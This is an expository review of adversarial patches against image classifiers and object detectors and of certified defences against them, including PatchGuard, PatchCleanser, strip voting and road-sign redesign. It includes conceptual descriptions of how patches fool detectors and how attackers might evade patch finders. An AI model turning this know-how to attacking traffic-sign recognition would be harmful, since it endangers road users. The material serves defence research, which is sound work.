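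According to Na and colleagues, Liu and others found in 2018 that patches made for classifiers do not work against object detectors. A detector such as YOLOv5 multiplies the probability of a class by a separate score for whether the region contains an object, and training a patch on a classifier does nothing to raise that second score. If a patch gets 0.9 for "toaster" but only 0.05 for being an object, the result is 0.045, and the detector will normally discard it.

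Patches made for detectors fit the prediction better. When Na and colleagues put a creating patch on the background, the detector drew a box about the size of the patch and labelled it as the false product. When the patch overlapped a real product, the box was about the size of that product. So a patch in an empty part of the scene can show up as one extra object.

However, the patches sometimes also disrupted detection of other objects in the scene. The creating patches for snacks cut the share of real products that YOLOv5 found from nearly 100% to about 60%, compared with 87% for patches of random noise. Some of the patches lay on top of products, so this doesn't show how much a patch affects the detection of products away from it. The hiding patches also show that a pattern covering only part of an object can make a detector miss the whole object.

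The available labels also affect the result. Huang and colleagues applied an untargeted perturbation to different collections of photographs and classified them with one CLIP model. The model classified 88% of the images as "ship" with the CIFAR-10 labels, and 99% as "ray", the fish, with the CIFAR-100 labels. With a list of places, the most frequent label was "cheese factory", at 31%, although the pattern looked like buildings to people. A pattern without a fixed target may therefore seem to promote one class when it only resembles that class more than the others on the list.

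### Which limits also apply to helpful patches

Blurring, poor printing and steep angles also weaken a helpful patch, but it can still work at reduced strength where an attack would fail. In the earlier example, the toaster class trailed by 1 in an unclear photograph of a toaster, and a helpful patch added 4. If the camera halves the patch's effect, the patch adds 2 and the toaster class still leads by 1. An attack patch might add 11 to make the classifier report "toaster" for an object whose own class leads by 8. At half strength it adds only 5.5, so the attack fails.

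This may be why Salman and colleagues' printed patches helped even though they weren't specially trained for printers or cameras. In a detector, too, a helpful patch only has to strengthen a box that the real object already supports. Si and colleagues' helpful patches, designed on two detectors, improved results on three others, whereas Na and colleagues' false products hardly transferred. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but their results fit this account.

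A helpful patch is also easier to place. The owner of a landing pad can mount the pattern in the best position and keep it clean, while an attacker has to use whatever surface they can reach.

The owner still needs gradients, however, and taking them from a poor substitute for the target network can do harm, as it did with Wang and colleagues' borders. Training the pattern on several networks reduces this risk, but only if they are similar enough to those the pattern will be used on.

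Designing the surface of a whole object also requires an accurate simulator, whatever the target class. If the simulator leaves out sun glare on a wet landing pad, the program may put the most useful part of the pattern where the glare will hide it. Only a test with a real drone and real fog could show how much of its advantage Salman and colleagues' landing pad keeps outside the simulator.

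## Removing patches, and designing signs that withstand them

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to the kind of change it trains on. If the training limits changes to 8/255 per pixel value, the network learns to classify images correctly even when every value changes slightly. This doesn't prepare it for a patch, which can turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times as large. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, two adversarially trained encoders resisted small perturbations but not patches, although the patches may have been unusually big. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, knew of no defence that covers both kinds of attack.

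However, a patch is confined to one area, which helps the defender. If it covers 2% of an image, the other 98% of the pixels are unchanged. If a program classifies several parts of the image separately, some of its answers will be free of the attacker's influence, even if the defender can't tell which ones. A perturbation spread over the whole image alters every part.

### Finding the patch and blanking it out

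The obvious way to remove patches is to train a second network to find them. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) does this for object detectors. It marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, extends the marked area to a full square in case it missed some, and blanks out the square. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut the standard measure of detection from 49.0 to 14.4, and blanking them out brought it back to 45.0. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, the attack success rate fell from 8.0% to 2.2%.

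An attacker who knows about the patch finder can try to design a patch that it misses. Levine and Feizi (2020) report in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that other researchers broke the best practical defence of the time, reducing its accuracy on ImageNet to 14%. Liu and colleagues trained their finder on patches designed to evade it, and it held up well, but tests cover only the attacks someone thought to try. New patches are a problem even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) found in *The Unseen Adversaries* that features from VGG16 were best for detecting patches seen in training, while features from a vision transformer were better for unfamiliar ones.

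Other researchers therefore looked for guarantees. A certified defence includes a calculation that can show, for a particular image, that no patch up to a given size can change the answer, whatever its appearance or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the program classifies correctly and for which the calculation succeeds. Accuracy under an actual attack with such a patch is at least this high.

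### Masking the strongest evidence

*PatchGuard* starts from the grid of cells near the end of a convolutional network. Each cell in ResNet-50 can respond to a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than a standard image. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of cells favouring a wrong class from 60% to 84%.

PatchGuard uses networks in which each cell depends on a much smaller region of the image, for example 17 by 17 pixels. If these regions are $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring ones start $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most $(p + r - 1)/s$ cells in each direction, rounded up. With $p = 32$, $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, that is 6, so the patch can only affect cells within a 6 by 6 window.

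For each class, the program then sets negative evidence to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that class, deletes it and adds up the rest. It picks the class with the highest total. In the earlier example, a banana filled 20 cells that each contributed 10, and a patch reached 4 cells that each contributed 50 to "toaster". Deleting a window of 4 cells cuts "toaster" from 200 points to 0 and "banana" from 200 to 160.

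An attacker might keep the evidence in the patch low so that the program deletes a different window. Let $t$ be the evidence for "toaster" outside the patch, $e$ the evidence inside it, and $e'$ the evidence in the deleted window. The program deletes the strongest window, so $e'$ is at least $e$, and the remaining total, $t + e - e'$, is at most $t$. The patch therefore cannot raise the total evidence for "toaster" above the amount in the rest of the image.

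Both the patch and the mask can take points from the true class. In the example, the patch could cover 4 banana cells and the mask could delete another 4, leaving 120 points. PatchGuard certifies the image if the true class still scores highest in this worst case for every possible position of the patch. The feature-norm clipping of Yu and colleagues addresses the same weakness, but it only shrinks strong cells and does not prove that the classification will hold.

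### Comparing predictions under masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moves the masks from the network's cells to the image itself, so it works with any classifier. It arranges the masks so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever the patch is. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, six mask positions along each side are enough if each mask is 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

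The program classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each prediction that differs from the majority, it keeps the mask that produced that prediction and adds every other mask in turn. If all of these two-mask predictions match the minority prediction, the program returns that label. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

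This procedure always gives the right label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose a patch on a picture of a banana makes most of the predictions "toaster". One mask hides the patch, so at least one prediction is "banana". Adding any second mask to that image still gives "banana", so the program accepts that label. A wrong dissenting prediction, such as "kettle", must come from a mask that leaves at least part of the patch visible. One of the second masks hides the patch and changes the prediction to "banana", so the program rejects "kettle".

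To certify a test image, the researchers only have to run the classifier on the clean image with every combination of one or two masks. For 36 masks, there are 666 combinations.

### Voting over narrow strips

Levine and Feizi let the classifier see only a narrow vertical strip of the image at a time. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used the same method with strips 19 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. One strip starts at each column and wraps round at the edge, so there are 224 strips. The classifier predicts a class from each strip, and the most common prediction becomes the final one.

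Suppose the patch is 32 pixels wide. A strip touches it if the strip starts in any of the patch's 32 columns or in the 18 columns to the left of it. The patch can therefore affect at most

$$32 + 19 - 1 = 50$$

votes, and the other 174 stay the same. Each affected vote can move from the leading class to its rival, which narrows the lead by two. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe.

In this example, a patch can change at most 50 votes. If "banana" has 150 votes and "toaster" has 40, the worst possible patch changes the count to 100 against 90, and "banana" still wins. If the count is 140 against 50, such a patch could make it 90 against 100, so the image gets no certificate, even though a patch that changes all 50 votes to "toaster" may not exist.

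The guarantee does not cover small changes spread across the whole image, because they affect all 224 strips. When Levine and Feizi attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier this way, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### What the guarantees cost

The table shows ImageNet results for square patches of three sizes. Without a defence, a ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ordinary photographs right, and vision transformers like those in the table get 82% to 85%.

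| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, ResNet-50 | 44% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| PatchGuard | 54–55% | 32% | 26% | 20% |
| Strip voting, vision transformer | 69% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 84% | 66% | 62% | 59% |

Accuracy on unpatched images depends largely on how much of the image the classifier receives at once. A strip shows about 8% of the image, while PatchCleanser's masks usually leave more than 80% visible. Vision transformers classify strips better than convolutional networks do, and they can save time by skipping the hidden squares. Strip voting with a ResNet-50 took 150 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 0.67 seconds for an ordinary ResNet-50. Salman, Jain and colleagues reduced this to 3.2 seconds by using a vision transformer and only every tenth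 strip, and certified accuracy was still 37% for a patch covering 2% of the image.

The guarantees of all three methods hold only for patches up to some size. PatchGuard's designer chooses the window in advance, and the method certifies nothing against a patch that could affect more cells than the window holds. PatchCleanser's masks must be large enough to hide the patch. Strip voting has no preset limit, but the lead it requires grows with the patch. With strips 19 pixels wide, a patch 94 pixels wide, or about 18% of the image, can affect 112 votes. The lead would then have to exceed 224, but there are only 224 votes, so even a unanimous vote is not provably safe.

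The number of patches also matters. Two patches, each 16 pixels wide, can affect 34 votes each, or 68 in total. A single patch 32 pixels wide can affect only 50, though it covers twice the area of the two combined. Xiang and colleagues describe how to adapt PatchCleanser to several patches, but the figures in the table are for one.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Masking is still the main approach. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image and extends it to classifiers that give several.

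Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that only one round of masks gives 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Exactly six of their masks hide any given patch. When the predictions for the masked images disagree, the program returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if no class does.

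Their theorems prove how many masks this coverage needs, but not that the rule always picks the right class. Suppose there are 100 masks and the picture shows a banana. The six masks that hide the patch give "banana". If the patch turns 93 of the other 94 predictions into "toaster" and leaves one as "banana", then "banana" appears seven times. No class appears exactly six times, so the program returns "toaster". A guarantee has to rule out this kind of patch, so the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's figure. The method may not be faster, since by the paper's formula these settings need 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations.

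In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers certify clean test images whose labels they know, but a car's camera may capture an image that already contains a patch. Without the true label, the program can only check whether the masked predictions match the unmasked one. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction, covering the patch will produce a different prediction and the check will fail. PatchCleanser can still return the right label in this case, but it cannot certify that the label is correct.

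With strip voting, if the winning class leads by more than 100 votes in the camera's image, removing the patch could not change the winner. To provide this guarantee without voting's loss of accuracy, Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at a time. For a patch 16 pixels wide, they report that their method succeeds on 35.1% of ImageNet images and that PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, succeeds on none. The extra masks could require a lot of computation, since 36 masks give more than 66,000 combinations of up to four.

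Noise can also make a patch more effective. Kumar and Agarwal took ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues and added noise to the patched images. With one kind of noise, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 7% to 30%, and accuracy fell from 61% to 12%. They did not test the noise without the patches, so it may account for some of the lost accuracy, but noise alone would rarely produce the patch's target class.

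Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 photographs of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the photographs on a small network and 4.8% on a ResNet-50.

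A sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle, so on the small network a mask at the border produced an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks produced 50% to 59%. The method certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images with pairs of masks, half of the time choosing one from the middle of the image. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. On the ResNet-50, accuracy with the defence but no patch fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The original figures understate PatchCleanser's performance, since its inventors also train classifiers on partly covered images. Training can teach a classifier to use the edge of a digit that sticks out from behind a mask, but not to read a digit that is completely hidden.

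### Signs that every part identifies

A road authority could instead put the information that identifies a sign in more than one place on it. *RED* (Robust Environmental Design; Yang, 2024) replaced the plain background of each type of sign with a grid of coloured squares and kept the sign's shape and text. The aim is for any small part of the sign to be enough to identify it.

At each training step, the program puts the current colours on photographs of the signs, adjusting for perspective and lighting. It hides all but a small part of each image and computes the classifier's loss on what remains. It then changes both the colours and the classifier's weights to lower that loss. In use, the classifier looks at many small parts of the sign and takes a majority vote, as in Levine and Feizi's method. Yang tested this on 16 types of US sign and 43 types of German sign:

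| Signs | Method | No patch | 10% patch | 30% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary | No defence | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| US, ordinary | Voting | 82% | 75% | 63% |
| US, redesigned | Voting | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| German, ordinary | No defence | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| German, ordinary | Voting | 84% or 96% | 91% | 87% |
| German, redesigned | Voting | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Yang gives two accuracy figures for ordinary German signs with voting and no patch. The higher one is more plausible, because accuracy was 91% even with a 10% patch.

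On US signs, the new design removed the loss of ordinary accuracy caused by voting and nearly all of the damage from the patch. Several small patches are harder for voting to handle. When they covered 30%, they reduced accuracy to 59% on ordinary US signs but only to 93% on redesigned ones. These accuracies were measured under particular attacks and are not certified, so a better attack could lower them.

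Yang also printed eight of the redesigned signs on boards and took about 50 photographs of each in different places, weather and light. With a rectangular patch covering 30%, accuracy was 95% on the US signs and 99% on the German ones, about the same as in the simulated images. This is good evidence that the colours survive printing and photography, but weaker evidence about physical attacks, because Yang doesn't mention printing the patches and the ordinary signs used for comparison came from existing photographs.

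The number of squares in the grid also matters. The next table shows how often the classifier was right when it saw only part of an unpatched sign.

| Visible part | US, ordinary | US, 3 × 3 grid | US, 10 × 10 grid | German, ordinary | German, 3 × 3 grid | German, 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 96% | 90% | 48% | 61% | 50% |
| 20% | 65% | 99% | 92% | 71% | 98% | 88% |
| 26% | 78% | 99% | 99% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
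| 40% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

The coarse grid did at least as well as the fine one throughout. One likely reason is that small squares blend together in a low-resolution photograph, like the fine detail in Bagley and colleagues' patches. When only 13% of a sign was visible, the new design helped much less on German signs. There are more German signs to tell apart, and such a small piece may show only one or two colours.

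### How much of the gain is due to the pattern

Salman and colleagues optimised their helpful patches for a fixed classifier, so any gain came from the patch, but Yang trained the classifier together with the signs. The rise from 63% to 95% therefore came from both the new signs and the classifier's training on them, and does not show how well an existing car would recognise the new signs.

It is also unclear how much the optimised colours matter. A classifier trained on signs with a different random colour grid for each type might do nearly as well, because different parts of the grid would each still indicate the sign's type. Testing this would separate the benefit of optimising the colours from the benefit of having any colour code.

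Shua and colleagues offer some evidence that the sign and the classifier have to change together. They redesigned the symbols on seven signs, and the symbols' colours, using adversarial training throughout. For each sign, the program tried alternative symbols, kept the one with the highest accuracy under attack, and then adjusted the colours by following the gradient. When they trained the classifier first and changed only the colours afterwards, they could not make it more robust, because it was already most robust on the original colours. Changing the signs and the classifier together raised accuracy under attack by up to about 25 percentage points over the best existing methods, in tests on synthetic images.

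### What redesign would need in practice

Designing an object to withstand patches requires control over how it is made. Road authorities control their signs, but as Yang notes, nobody can redesign pedestrians or wild animals. Replacing signs also takes time, and cars would have to recognize both versions until the old ones were gone, so an attacker could target an old sign.

Vehicle makers would have to agree on the design and train their classifiers on it. In one respect this is easier than making a helpful patch for unfamiliar networks, because each maker could train on the published signs without access to anyone else's weights. But Yang optimised the colours with a single simple type of network, so before a road authority adopted the signs, other makers would need to train their own networks on them and test whether they work as well.

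The makers would also have to agree on which attack the signs should resist, because a sign can have only one design. Shua and colleagues' program produced different symbols and colours to resist small changes across the whole image than it did to resist patches. The researchers left defending against both attacks to future work.

Finally, people have to be able to read the signs. A stop sign's red background is itself a signal, and a coloured grid weakens it, perhaps most for colour-blind drivers. Yang did not test the new signs on people. Shua and colleagues made smaller changes and kept the outer shapes, because a triangle means a warning. In their user study, people recognised the signs designed to withstand one of the two attacks as well as the standard signs, and those designed to withstand the other slightly less well.
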